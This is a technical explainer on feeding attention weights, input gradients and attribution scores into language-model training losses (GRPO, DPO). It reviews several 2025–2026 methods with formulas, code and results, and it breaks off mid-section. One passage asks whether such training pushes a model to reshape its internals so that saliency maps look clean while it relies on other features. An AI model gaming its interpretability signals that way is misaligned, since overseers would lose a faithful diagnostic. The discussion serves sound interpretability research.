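# Using a model's own attention, gradients and attributions in its training loss

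## What saliency signals are and how they enter a training loss

A saliency signal is a score, read from a neural network, that researchers take to show which parts of an input mattered to the output. The main kinds are attention weights, input gradients and attribution scores. Engineers mostly use them to check whether a trained model relies on sensible features. Some methods also use them during training, either to set how strongly a model learns from each token (a word or piece of a word) or as a quantity to optimise. Drucker and Le Cun penalised the size of input gradients in 1992 to improve generalisation, as Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) recount in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Most versions for large language models date from 2025 and 2026.

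Attention can show which words in a model's answer affect the rest of it. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a school maths problem: Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost five dollars, so how much does he spend over 30 days? The model began "To determine how much Terry spends", worked out 60 yogurts at 1.25 dollars each, and reached 75 dollars. Later tokens in the answer attended strongly to "much" and weakly to "over". The researchers then replaced each word in turn and let the model continue from there. When "many" replaced "much", the model counted packs of four instead of using the price per yogurt, and still reached 75. When "long" replaced "much", it solved a different problem, working out how many days 50 dollars' worth of yogurt would last. When "in" replaced "over", the rest of the answer stayed the same.

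This example makes the effect look stronger than it usually is, since "how long" would redirect almost any sentence. The pattern held across 70 problems but was weaker. The overlap in content words between the old and new continuations averaged 0.53 after changes at high-attention tokens and 0.63 after changes at low-attention ones.

During training, a program can mark each response right or wrong because the problem has a known answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then strengthen or weaken all the tokens of a response equally. In one version of their method, Li, Dong and colleagues rank the tokens by the attention they receive from later tokens and multiply the update on the top 40% by 1.5.

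### The three signals

**Attention weights.** A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains many attention heads in many layers. At each position a head compares a query vector $q_t$ with a key vector $k_s$ from every position so far, and turns the results into shares that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

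Here $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As a diagnostic, a map of these weights shows which positions a head attends to, and so which tokens later positions repeatedly attend to. Reducing the map to one number per token requires choosing which heads, layers and distances to include. Li, Dong and colleagues average the heads that attend over the longest distances, in layers from the middle third of the network, and count only the attention a token receives from positions 10 to 100 tokens later. Other methods average every head in the last layer.

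The **input gradient** $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the derivative of the model's output $f$ (or of its loss) with respect to its input. For $f(x) = \sigma(2x_1 + 0.1x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the gradient at the origin is (0.5, 0.025), so the output there is twenty times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second. In text models, each token enters as a vector called an embedding, so the gradient has many numbers per token, and a method must combine them into one score. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sums their absolute values.

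Ross and colleagues used input gradients to diagnose a shortcut in a network trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They put a small grey patch in a corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, while the same network trained and tested without patches scored 96%. The input gradients were large on the patch, which showed that the network was relying on it. However, input gradients can shrink towards zero even for a feature that determined the prediction, because the logistic curve is nearly flat far from the decision boundary.

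**Attribution scores.** An attribution score credits part of an output to one feature or token. The direct way to get one is to remove the token and see what happens. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, replace token $t$ of a worked solution with a padding symbol and measure how far the model's probabilities for the final answer move:

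$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\big)$$

$P$ and $P^{(t)}$ are the answer probabilities before and after the replacement, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If replacing a token changes the probabilities of two answers from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the score is 0.37.

This needs one extra pass through the model for every token. The version that takes less compute multiplies a gradient by the input, $|\langle g_t, e_t\rangle|$, where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to it. One backward pass then scores the whole solution. Li, Kang and colleagues first add a little random noise to the embeddings and differentiate the resulting shift in the answer. Without the noise, there would be no shift and the gradient would be zero everywhere. As diagnostics, both versions are narrower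 than attention because they measure only which tokens this particular answer depended on.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map over a sentence is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model. The paper also imagines a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is not. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighting shows which answers are correct, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached them.

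Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. The usual test is erasure. Deleting the tokens that the explanation ranks highest should change the prediction, and deleting the lowest-ranked tokens should not. But a text with missing tokens is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, found that different ways of filling the gaps gave different results for the same kind of model. Another test is to randomise the model's weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the argument that a method explains nothing about the model if its explanations stay the same after this change. No method passes every test on every input, and Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter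 of degree.

A saliency signal's usefulness in training is separate from its faithfulness. Li, Dong and colleagues state that they treat attention maps only as a way to find influential positions, not as unbiased explanations. A token weight can raise a benchmark score for many reasons, so a higher score is weak evidence that the weight was faithful.

### Where a token weight goes

Language models learn from text by next-token prediction. The loss is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$, where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the actual token $y_t$ given the tokens before it. A loss weight $w_t$ multiplies each token's term, so the loss becomes $-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$.

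Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed text with responses that the model writes itself. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) the model writes several responses to one prompt, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

With four responses, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0), the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Ignoring the mechanisms that limit the size of each step, the update for a response is $A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$. The advantage $A_i$ has no index $t$, so filler and the decisive step get identical credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that this follows from rewarding only the finished response. Saliency methods replace $A_i$ with $w_t A_i$, so credit can vary by token.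 A larger weight $w_t$ makes the update raise a token's probability more strongly in a good response and lower it more strongly in a bad one. The weights have no effect when all the responses to a prompt score the same, because every advantage is then zero.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs no reward during training, only pairs of responses in which $y^+$ is preferred to $y^-$. It compares the model with a fixed reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before training. With token weights added, the loss for a pair is

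$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t w_t^+ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^+)} \;-\; \beta \sum_t w_t^- \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^-)}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and plain DPO sets every weight to 1. Because the weights sit inside $\sigma$, they affect how far the pair already counts as learned, as well as which tokens move.

Weighting tokens can also change the overall size of the updates. Multiplying 40% of the advantages by 1.5 and leaving the rest unchanged raises the average weight to 1.2, so part of the effect could come from larger updates. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, normalise their weights to average 1 over each response, and Li, Kang and colleagues do the same for GRPO.

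### Four ways into training

Multiplying the loss by a saliency signal, as above, is the mildest way to use one. The labels or rewards still determine which outputs are good, and the signal only changes how much each part of the loss counts.

A signal can also select what to mask in the input. For each batch of examples, Ismail and colleagues compute the input gradients of the current model, overwrite the $k$ features with the smallest gradients to get an altered input $\tilde{x}$, and minimise

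$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The added term penalizes differences between the model's predictions with and without the features that have the lowest gradients. In images, random values replace those pixels. In text, the preceding high-gradient word replaces each low-gradient word, so the sentence length stays the same.

Other methods put the signal itself into the loss, either to penalise it or to match it to a target. Ross and colleagues penalise input gradients on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trains a student to match a teacher's attention over the positions available to both. The teacher is given the problem and a reference solution, while the student is given only the problem.

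Finally, the signal can be part of the reward. *VAttnPO* (2026), a method for models that take images, compares each generated token's attention over the image with a reference region and scores the match from 0 to 1. It then subtracts the response's average score, so that tokens scoring above average gain credit and those scoring below lose it. A signal added to the reward can turn a penalty into a bonus, which a signal that only multiplies an advantage cannot do.

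### Detached or differentiated, live or frozen

Suppose a loss weight comes from the model being trained, so that it too depends on $\theta$. Writing $\ell_t$ for the unweighted loss on token $t$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_t w_t \ell_t = \sum_t w_t \nabla_\theta \ell_t + \sum_t \ell_t \nabla_\theta w_t$$

The first sum improves predictions, especially where the weight is high. The second changes the weights. Suppose two tokens have losses of 3 and 0.1 and weights of 0.5 each, for a total of 1.55. Shifting the weights to 0.1 and 0.9 cuts the total to 0.39 without improving either prediction. Detaching the weight, which means treating it as a constant, removes the second sum and prevents this.

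In code it is one call. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, part of a widely used deep-learning library, promises that the result "will never require gradient". For a single response:

```python
logp, attn = model(prompt, response)   # log-probabilities and attention map
score = attention_received(attn)       # one saliency score per token
w = len(score) * score / score.sum()   # weights that average 1
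w = w.detach()                         # from here on, w is a constant
loss = -(w * advantage * logp).mean()
loss.backward()                        # gradients reach logp, not w
```

Without the fourth line, gradients would flow through the weight. This can cause problems other than the model shifting weight away from its errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) studies a model that estimates the chance of error at each step of a solution and averages those estimates, giving more weight to the higher ones. If the weights are not detached, the steps with the highest estimates get an even stronger update, which the paper calls self-reinforcing.

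When designers want to change the model's attention itself, they differentiate the loss through it. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the advantage by the distance between the model's current attention and its attention when it wrote the response, and lets the gradient flow into the attention scores. A loss can also combine detached and differentiated terms. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), which studies models that reason about sound recordings, multiplies the share of attention that goes to the audio, which is differentiated, by a detached token weight.

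Detaching a saliency signal stops the loss from changing it by backpropagating through it, but training can still change it indirectly. Reinforcement learning, for example, raises a reward without any gradient through it, by making the responses that earned it more likely. Similarly, the masking method uses gradients only to choose which features to overwrite, yet Ismail and colleagues designed its loss to drive the gradients of irrelevant features towards zero.

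Signals also differ in where they come from. A live signal is recomputed from the current model as it trains. Li, Dong and colleagues keep a separate copy of the model just to read attention, and synchronise it after each update. A frozen signal comes from a fixed checkpoint or another model. Huang and colleagues prompt the reference model to choose the better of two responses and record the attention from its one-token answer to each word. These weights stay the same throughout training. *TIS-DPO* (2024) also treats its token weights as fixed, precomputed values. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) takes its attributions from a separate reward model, a network trained to grade reasoning steps.

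A frozen weight is already detached, because it doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. When the frozen signal is used as a target instead, it stays fixed while the live signal moves towards it. *NAS-PO* (2026) pulls current attention towards a detached record of slightly earlier attention on responses that scored above average.

These choices bear on three questions. The first is whether a saliency signal still works as a diagnostic after it has been used in training, or whether the map keeps looking clean while the model comes to rely on something else. The second is whether feedback entrenches early mistakes or corrects them, since a live weight shapes each update to the model and the updated model then produces the next weight. The third is whether this kind of training pushes a model to rearrange its internals so that the signal scores well, and whether detaching the signal is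 enough to prevent that.

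## Attention maps as token weights

Attention is the saliency signal that takes the least compute to turn into token weights, because a model already computes it when it reads text. One extra pass over a finished response gives a score for every token. Estimating each token's value directly takes far more compute. VinePPO, a method from 2025, has the model write several continuations from points along a response and checks how many reach the right answer. The compute it needs grows with both the number of continuations and the length of the response, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026).

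After swapping words in the yogurt problem, Li and colleagues trained models with attention-based token weights and compared the results with several controls.

### From an attention map to a weight

Training software for large models normally uses a fast implementation of attention that never stores the full attention map. Li and colleagues therefore run three copies of the model. One generates responses, one is trained, and a third, slower copy keeps its attention maps and is synchronised after every update. After a checker marks a response, the slower copy processes the prompt and response together in a single pass, and the program saves the maps from five layers spaced across the middle third of the network. With a 4-billion-parameter model and responses of about a thousand tokens, this took 1.6 seconds of a 72-second training step.

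The program then sorts the attention heads by how far back they look. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the average distance over the response positions $\mathcal{R}$ is

$$d^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}}\sum_{s \le t}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

The 30% of heads with the shortest distances form a local group, and the 30% with the longest form a global group. Averaging within each group gives two maps, $\bar\alpha^{\mathrm{loc}}$ and $\bar\alpha^{\mathrm{glob}}$, each with one score per token.

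The local map supplies the windowed average attention distance (WAAD):

$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t}\bar\alpha^{\mathrm{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

The window $W$ is 10 tokens, and any token further back is treated as 10 tokens away. If a token puts 70% of its attention on the token just before it, 20% on the token five places back and 10% on the token forty places back, its score is 0.7 + 1 + 1 = 2.7. The score stays low inside a stock phrase such as "by the way", where each word depends on its neighbours, and jumps where a new phrase begins.

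The global map supplies future attention influence (FAI), which is the average attention a token receives from later ones:

$$\mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)}\bar\alpha^{\mathrm{glob}}_{t,s}$$

$\mathcal{T}(s)$ contains the response positions from 10 to 100 tokens after $s$. "Much" ranked high on FAI and "over" ranked low. Li and colleagues call high-FAI tokens anchors and describe a rhythm in which the model looks back, opens a phrase and then writes an anchor. The evidence for this rhythm is moderate. In 70 problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks fell on or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% when the researchers shuffled the positions.

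They tried three ways of choosing which tokens to boost:

- Local-chunk credit picks the tokens where WAAD changes most from one token to the next.
- Global-anchor credit picks the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI.
- Coupled credit starts from the anchors. Where an anchor sits inside a phrase and follows almost automatically from its opening, the rule moves part of the anchor's bonus to the token that opened the phrase.

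Suppose five of eight responses to a problem are right. GRPO then gives every token in a right response an advantage of about 0.8. Under global-anchor credit, a token in the top 40% gets 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the rest stay at 0.8. If the coupled rule moved half of an anchor's bonus to the phrase opener, each would get 1.0. In the three wrong responses, the advantage is about −1.3, or about −1.9 for boosted tokens. GRPO also stops pushing a token once its probability has moved a set distance from its value when the model wrote the response, and the multiplier makes the push larger but doesn't change this limit.

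Li and colleagues detach the multiplier. This makes little difference here because a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't move a token into or out of the top 40%.

### Results and controls

The researchers trained small models from the Qwen3 family. In Countdown, the model must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into a target number. The maths column averages five sets of competition and textbook problems, and ZebraLogic contains puzzles about arranging items to fit a list of clues. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

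| Tokens boosted | Countdown (4B model) | Maths (8B model) | ZebraLogic (4B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 52.6 | 39.4 | 83.9 |
| Random | 55.0 | 39.6 | 89.3 |
| Those the model was least sure of | 57.7 | 40.1 | 90.3 |
| Local-chunk | 59.9 | 41.3 | 91.4 |
| Global-anchor | 60.4 | 42.1 | 93.2 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 43.2 | 93.5 |
| Lowest-ranked 40% under the coupled rule | – | 32.5 | – |

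The Countdown test has 512 puzzles, so each score has a sampling error of about two points. The 2.4-point gain from random tokens could be due to chance, but the 10.5-point gain from the coupled rule is too large for that. On a broader question-answering test the gain was smaller, from 48.0 to 50.1.

The random control tests whether uneven or larger updates help regardless of which tokens receive them. They did not help on the maths problems, where random boosting added 0.2 points and the coupled rule added 3.8. Extending the coupled rule to every token, which is close to multiplying all the advantages by 1.5, gave a score of 39.8. The choice of tokens therefore accounts for most of the maths gain. On ZebraLogic, however, random boosting produced 5.4 of the 9.6 points gained, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on using attention to choose tokens.

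The bottom-ranked control shows that the ranking is not arbitrary, because boosting the lowest 40% of tokens scored seven points less than boosting random tokens. The control is weaker evidence about why the ranking works. The exact wording of low-ranked tokens may hardly matter, in which case boosting them teaches the model noise. A score that avoided such tokens would help training even if it were a poor guide to what the answer depended on.

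Neither control tests the choices that went into the score. With the 4B model, the coupled rule scored 39.2 on maths using sorted heads, compared with 37.1 for plain GRPO. Its score fell to 36.5 when Li and colleagues averaged all the heads instead of sorting them, to 35.1 when they sampled layers from the whole network, and to 34.8 when they let FAI also count attention from the nearest tokens. All three results are below plain GRPO, so in these tests attention was a useful weight only when it came from particular heads, layers and token distances.

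The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks as the main results, and the setting they kept is the best in each comparison. The results are especially sensitive to the share of tokens boosted. With the 8B model, the gain over GRPO is 3.8 points at 40%, 1.2 at 20% and 0.8 at 60%. Random boosting had no heads, layers or distances to tune, so tuning probably explains some of the gap between it and the coupled rule. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the method also helped models outside those comparisons. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 20.5 to 26.3 (20.8 with random boosting), and a Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 47.3 to 49.3 (47.2 with random boosting).

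Attention also did better than some ways of assigning credit that need more compute. One of these, ThinkPRM, a separate model that grades each step of a solution, reached 41.0 on the 8B maths average.

### FlowTracer: counting only attention that leads to the answer

A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute nothing to the answer, for instance if the tokens attending to it belong to a line of reasoning that the model later drops. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to discount such attention with a method called FlowTracer.

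FlowTracer treats the prompt and response as a network with a link from each token $i$ to each later token $k$. The link's strength $W_{ik}$ is the attention weight from $k$ to $i$, averaged over the heads in the middle third of the layers. The strengths of the links into a token sum to one, because they are shares of that token's attention. The links out of a token have no fixed total, so a token that many later tokens attend to would appear to pass on more influence than it receives.

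The method corrects for this by working backwards from the answer. It gives the answer tokens a value of 1 and computes, for every other token,

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Here $h(i)$ measures how much of token $i$'s influence can reach the answer by any route. The reweighted links $W'_{ik}$ out of each token sum to one, and links into dead ends fall to zero. FlowTracer then splits one unit of flow evenly among the tokens of the question and passes it forward:

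$$f(k) = \sum_{i<k} f(i)\,W'_{ik}$$

A token's throughput is the flow entering it plus the flow leaving it. For tokens between the question and the answer, the two flows are equal, so ranking by throughput gives the same order as ranking by $f$.

For example, suppose tokens $a$ and $b$ both attend to a question token with weight 0.5, and the answer attends to $a$ with weight 0.6 and to $b$ with weight 0.2. Ignoring all other links, $h(a)$ is 0.6, $h(b)$ is 0.2, and the question token's value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The link to $a$ carries 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the flow and the link to $b$ carries 25%, whereas raw attention to the question token gives both links the same weight.

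FlowTracer then multiplies the advantages of the top 40% of tokens by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. With responses of up to about a thousand tokens, the maths average rose from 39.4 to 43.4 for the 8B model and from 37.1 to 39.4 for the 4B model. Boosting random tokens instead gave 39.6 and 37.2. With responses up to eight times longer, the gains over GRPO were 2.2 and 3.8 points respectively.

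Dong and colleagues also compare FlowTracer with a simpler attention baseline, which scores 41.3 with the 8B model and 38.6 with the 4B model, the same averages that Li and colleagues report for local-chunk credit. Li and colleagues' coupled rule had already reached 43.2 and 39.2 with these models, and 63.1 on Countdown, where FlowTracer scores 63.2. FlowTracer improves on the best earlier result by at most 0.2 points in these three settings. It adds 1.3 points for the 4B model with long responses, where there are more side branches to discount. The two papers share their two lead authors and most of their training set-up, so FlowTracer's results are not an independent replication.

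The boost factor has to stay in a narrow range. With the 4B model, a factor of 1.5 gave 39.4, 2 gave 33.3 and 3 gave 29.7. Using the flow values themselves as weights gave 28.7, more than eight points below plain GRPO. A few tokens carry most of the flow, so they dominate the update. Dong and colleagues conclude that flow ranks tokens reliably but that its exact values are not reliable.

### Why newlines rank so high

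The tokens with the highest flow are often punctuation marks, newlines, repeated variable names and arithmetic operators. Ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' maps, commas, full stops and line breaks received high attention across many layers and heads.

To find out which kind of token produced the gains, Dong and colleagues split the tokens into delimiters and content words, took the top 40% of each group by flow, and trained the 4B model with each selection alone. The model scored 38.8 with delimiters and 37.6 with content words, compared with 37.1 for GRPO and 39.4 for the full selection. Delimiters alone recovered 1.7 points of the full selection's 2.3-point gain over GRPO.

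Both teams suggest that the model uses these positions to store a summary of what it has worked out so far, which later tokens attend to. If so, an attention map that highlights many newlines could be faithful without being plausible, because a person checking the solution would not pick line breaks as the decisive steps.

However, this explanation doesn't fit well with what the weight does in training. The loss term for a newline depends on the probability the model gives to writing one, based on the tokens before it. It doesn't depend on what the network later stores at the newline's position. High attention shows that later tokens use this stored information, but the extra credit goes to the decision to end the line. The mismatch is smaller for a word like "much", where the choice of word itself redirects the solution.

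Learning where to end a line may well be useful, since line breaks determine how a solution is divided into steps. But that benefit would come from better formatting, and a program could find the line breaks without an attention map. Dong and colleagues chose their delimiters by flow, so their experiment cannot separate the value of the flow score from the value of boosting delimiters. The obvious control is to boost randomly chosen punctuation.

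### Do high-scoring tokens change the answer?

Both teams tested their scores by interfering with the model's reasoning. In 87.14% of trials in Li and colleagues' word-swap test, changes at high-FAI tokens altered the rest of the solution more than changes at low-FAI tokens did. The test measured word overlap, so a solution that reached the same answer by another route counted as a large change.

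Dong and colleagues looked at the final answer instead. They took 500 school maths problems, cut each response at a random point, and blocked the model's attention to 20% of the tokens before the cut. The model then rewrote the rest.

| Tokens blocked | Final answer changed | Answer switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

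In one problem, Julie read 12 pages of a 120-page book one day and 24 the next, and wants to read half of the remaining pages. The model had already worked out that 84 pages were left. When the high-flow tokens were blocked, it wrote that 120 pages were left and answered 120. When the low-flow tokens were blocked instead, it reasoned slightly differently but still gave the correct answer, 42.

The table shows a clear ordering, with random blocking between the two extremes, as expected if the score measures influence. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from losing particular information. The usual objection to erasure tests applies here, because a model that suddenly cannot attend to its own punctuation is in a situation unlike any in its training. In a second example, about a cyclist who rides at 25 miles an hour, the model with blocked high-flow tokens wrote that he "rides 25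 times every day" and ended by dividing 120 by 40, which looks like a general breakdown. Dong and colleagues also give no figure for rewriting the ending with nothing blocked, so some of the 14.9% in the bottom row may be ordinary variation between samples.

Replacing a token tests whether the choice of that token matters, while blocking attention to its position tests whether the information stored there matters. A weighted update reinforces the choice of token, but most of the evidence about delimiters concerns the stored information.

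Both teams ran these tests before their own reinforcement learning, and neither repeated its test on a model trained with the weights. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained only to predict text. Dong and colleagues name the same model in their main text but name Qwen3-4B, a further-trained version, in an appendix. Li and colleagues also checked the attention patterns on a Llama model and on general questions, but these checks measured how the scores relate to each other, again without training on the weights.

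The researchers validated the scores on the model at step 0, but the live attention map then picks tokens for 500 or 600 steps while the model changes. The scores could lose their connection to the answer during that time. The training curves might not show this, because both teams plot a running average of peak performance, which can rise or level off but never fall. The researchers could have checked by repeating the word-swap test on the trained models, which would have taken 70 problems and no new training.

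### Attention from other places

Token weights can also come from attention to something other than the response, or from a model other than the one being trained, as in the next two methods.

AT-RL, introduced in *Credit Where It's Due* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is for models that take images as well as text. It uses the attention of the model being trained to measure how much each generated token attends to the image, whereas FAI measures how much attention a token receives. AT-RL averages attention over the last four layers, corrects for the tendency of some positions to attract attention whatever they contain, and groups tokens with similar attention patterns into clusters. It then multiplies each token's advantage by its cluster's share of the response's total attention to the image. Because this share is a sum over tokens, a cluster can get a large weight just by containing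 many of them.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over five visual maths benchmarks was 45.0 before training, 47.3 after GRPO and 50.5 after GRPO with AT-RL. Jiao and colleagues also tested random and reversed weights on MathVerse, one of the five. The model scored 39.6 before training, 41.5 after GRPO, 38.1 with random weights and 36.8 with reversed weights. Random weights were roughly harmless in the text experiments, but here they left the model worse than before training, so results from a random control apply only to the weighting scheme it copies. As with text, raw attention was a poor weight. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 35.1, while AT-RL scored 34.2 without the correction for position and 37.5 with it.

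Jiao and colleagues state that training with AT-RL gradually sharpens the attention of these tokens to the image. They report benchmark scores and error counts after training but don't compare the attention maps before and after. Sharper maps after training would be direct evidence that weighting by attention changes attention, even without a loss term that trains the map itself.

In attention-weighted DPO, Huang and colleagues take token weights from the attention map of a frozen reference model, so the map doesn't change during training. The model acts as a judge of two responses. They average the last layer's attention over its heads and run each comparison in both orders, so that neither response gains from coming first. The first token of a response drew 8% to 13% of the attention to that response regardless of what the token was, so they reset it to an average weight. The most heavily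 weighted remaining tokens include "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", which is reasonable for a judge comparing what the responses concluded.

The results depend on the benchmark and the starting model. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length, rose from 49.0% with plain DPO to 60.8% with attention weighting. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, it fell from 54.0% to 52.1%. Starting from a less-trained version of the model, the win rate fell slightly on AlpacaEval and rose from 38.5% to 49.7% on Arena-Hard. The first and last layers gave better weights than the middle ones, whereas Li and colleagues found the middle layers best. Attention from a verdict and attention within a chain of reasoning evidently measure different kinds of token importance.

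Huang and colleagues also asked the reference model to write out importance ratings, from 1 to 5, for parts of each response. The model often failed to reproduce the text it was rating, so they discarded most of the data. Training on the rest still reached 61.4% on Arena-Hard, nine points above training with attention weights, though it did slightly worse on AlpacaEval. At least for judging preferences, a model's stated ratings can be competitive with a signal from inside the network.

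| Method | Whose attention | Which attention | Live or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Synchronised copy of the model in training | Between response tokens | Live |
| FlowTracer | The model in training | Routes from question to answer | Live |
| AT-RL | The model in training | From response tokens to the image | Live |
| Attention-weighted DPO | Reference model acting as judge | From the verdict to response tokens | Frozen |

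The frozen judge's weights cannot drift, but they also carry no information about where the trained model now attends.

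## Gradients and perturbation scores as token weights

Perturbation scores test more directly than attention whether an answer depends on a token, and gradients approximate them with less compute.

### Crediting tokens by their effect on the answer

Li, Kang and colleagues built Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR) on top of GRPO. The perturbation version, OAR-P, assigns credit to each token using a score $I_t$, which measures how much the answer's probabilities change when a padding symbol replaces that token.

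Masking a token with score $I_t$ can change the probability of a correct answer by at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, so a score as low as 0.0002 means a change of at most one percentage point. A high score doesn't guarantee a large change, because masking may only move probability from one wrong answer to another.

The test also keeps the rest of the solution fixed, which matters when a solution repeats itself. If the model works out that Terry eats 60 yogurts and then writes 60 × 1.25, masking the first "60" may barely affect the answer, because the second is still there. OAR-P therefore measures how much the answer depends on each token when the rest of the solution is already written, so it can miss an early choice that determined everything after it.

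The gradient version, OAR-G, adds a little random noise to the embeddings and scores each token from the gradient of the resulting shift in the answer. For small noise, the shift grows with the square of the noise, so its gradient grows in proportion to the noise. A token's score therefore depends partly on the random draw. It also measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas replacing a token with a padding symbol is a large change.

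To turn either score into credit, the program takes logarithms, rescales the scores in each response to run from 0 to 1, and computes

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} \hat I_t/\tau & \text{if } \hat I_t < \tau \\[2pt] 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{\hat I_t - \tau}{1-\tau} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat I_t$ is the rescaled score, $\tau$ is the threshold between suppressing and boosting, and $\beta$ sets the size of the boost. Dividing by the average makes the weights average 1. In the main runs, $\tau$ was 0.4 and $\beta$ was 2.

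| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Higher where the model was unsure | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

These are averages over maths benchmarks. For the two larger models, they combine single-attempt accuracy with the share of competition problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Random weights did not help, so the choice of tokens matters here, but a good choice does not require a signal from inside the model. KTAE, which scores tokens by how strongly they are associated with correct responses, reached 59.0 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

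OAR-G recovered roughly three-quarters or more of OAR-P's gain in each column. The update phase of training took 1.4 times as long per token with OAR-G as with GRPO. With OAR-P, it took 4.2 times as long as with GRPO when the masked copies were processed in parallel, and 18.7 times as long when they were processed one by one.

The two versions could pick different tokens and still get similar benchmark scores. Li, Kang and colleagues therefore tested the token scores separately on 500 solutions. They replaced a token with the model's second choice, let the model finish the solution from there, and counted the token as decisive if the answer switched between right and wrong. Both versions ranked decisive tokens higher than a score based on the model's uncertainty did, and OAR-P ranked them highest. This supports the approximation, although two scores can each find many decisive tokens and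 still disagree about the rest. The test used the model before reinforcement learning, as the attention studies did.

The gains depended heavily on the weighting formula. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, plain GRPO scored 75.8. OAR-G scored 78.1 with $\tau$ at 0.3 but 74.2 with $\tau$ at 0.7. Its score fell to 70.1 when the formula only suppressed tokens. When the formula only boosted them, training was unstable and the score fell to 61.3.

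The last result is puzzling. If $\beta$ was still 2, the boost-only weights ran from 1 to 3 before rescaling, so no token had more than three times the weight of another. The weights in the successful setting were more uneven, because the lowest was zero. All these versions rank the tokens in the same order, so ranking them faithfully would not be enough to make the method work.

### Gradients in preference training

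TI-DPO, the method in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, applies input gradients to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each response, the program takes the model's highest raw score, or logit, for the final token and differentiates it with respect to every earlier token's embedding. The sum of the absolute values of that gradient, its $L_1$ norm, is the token's importance:

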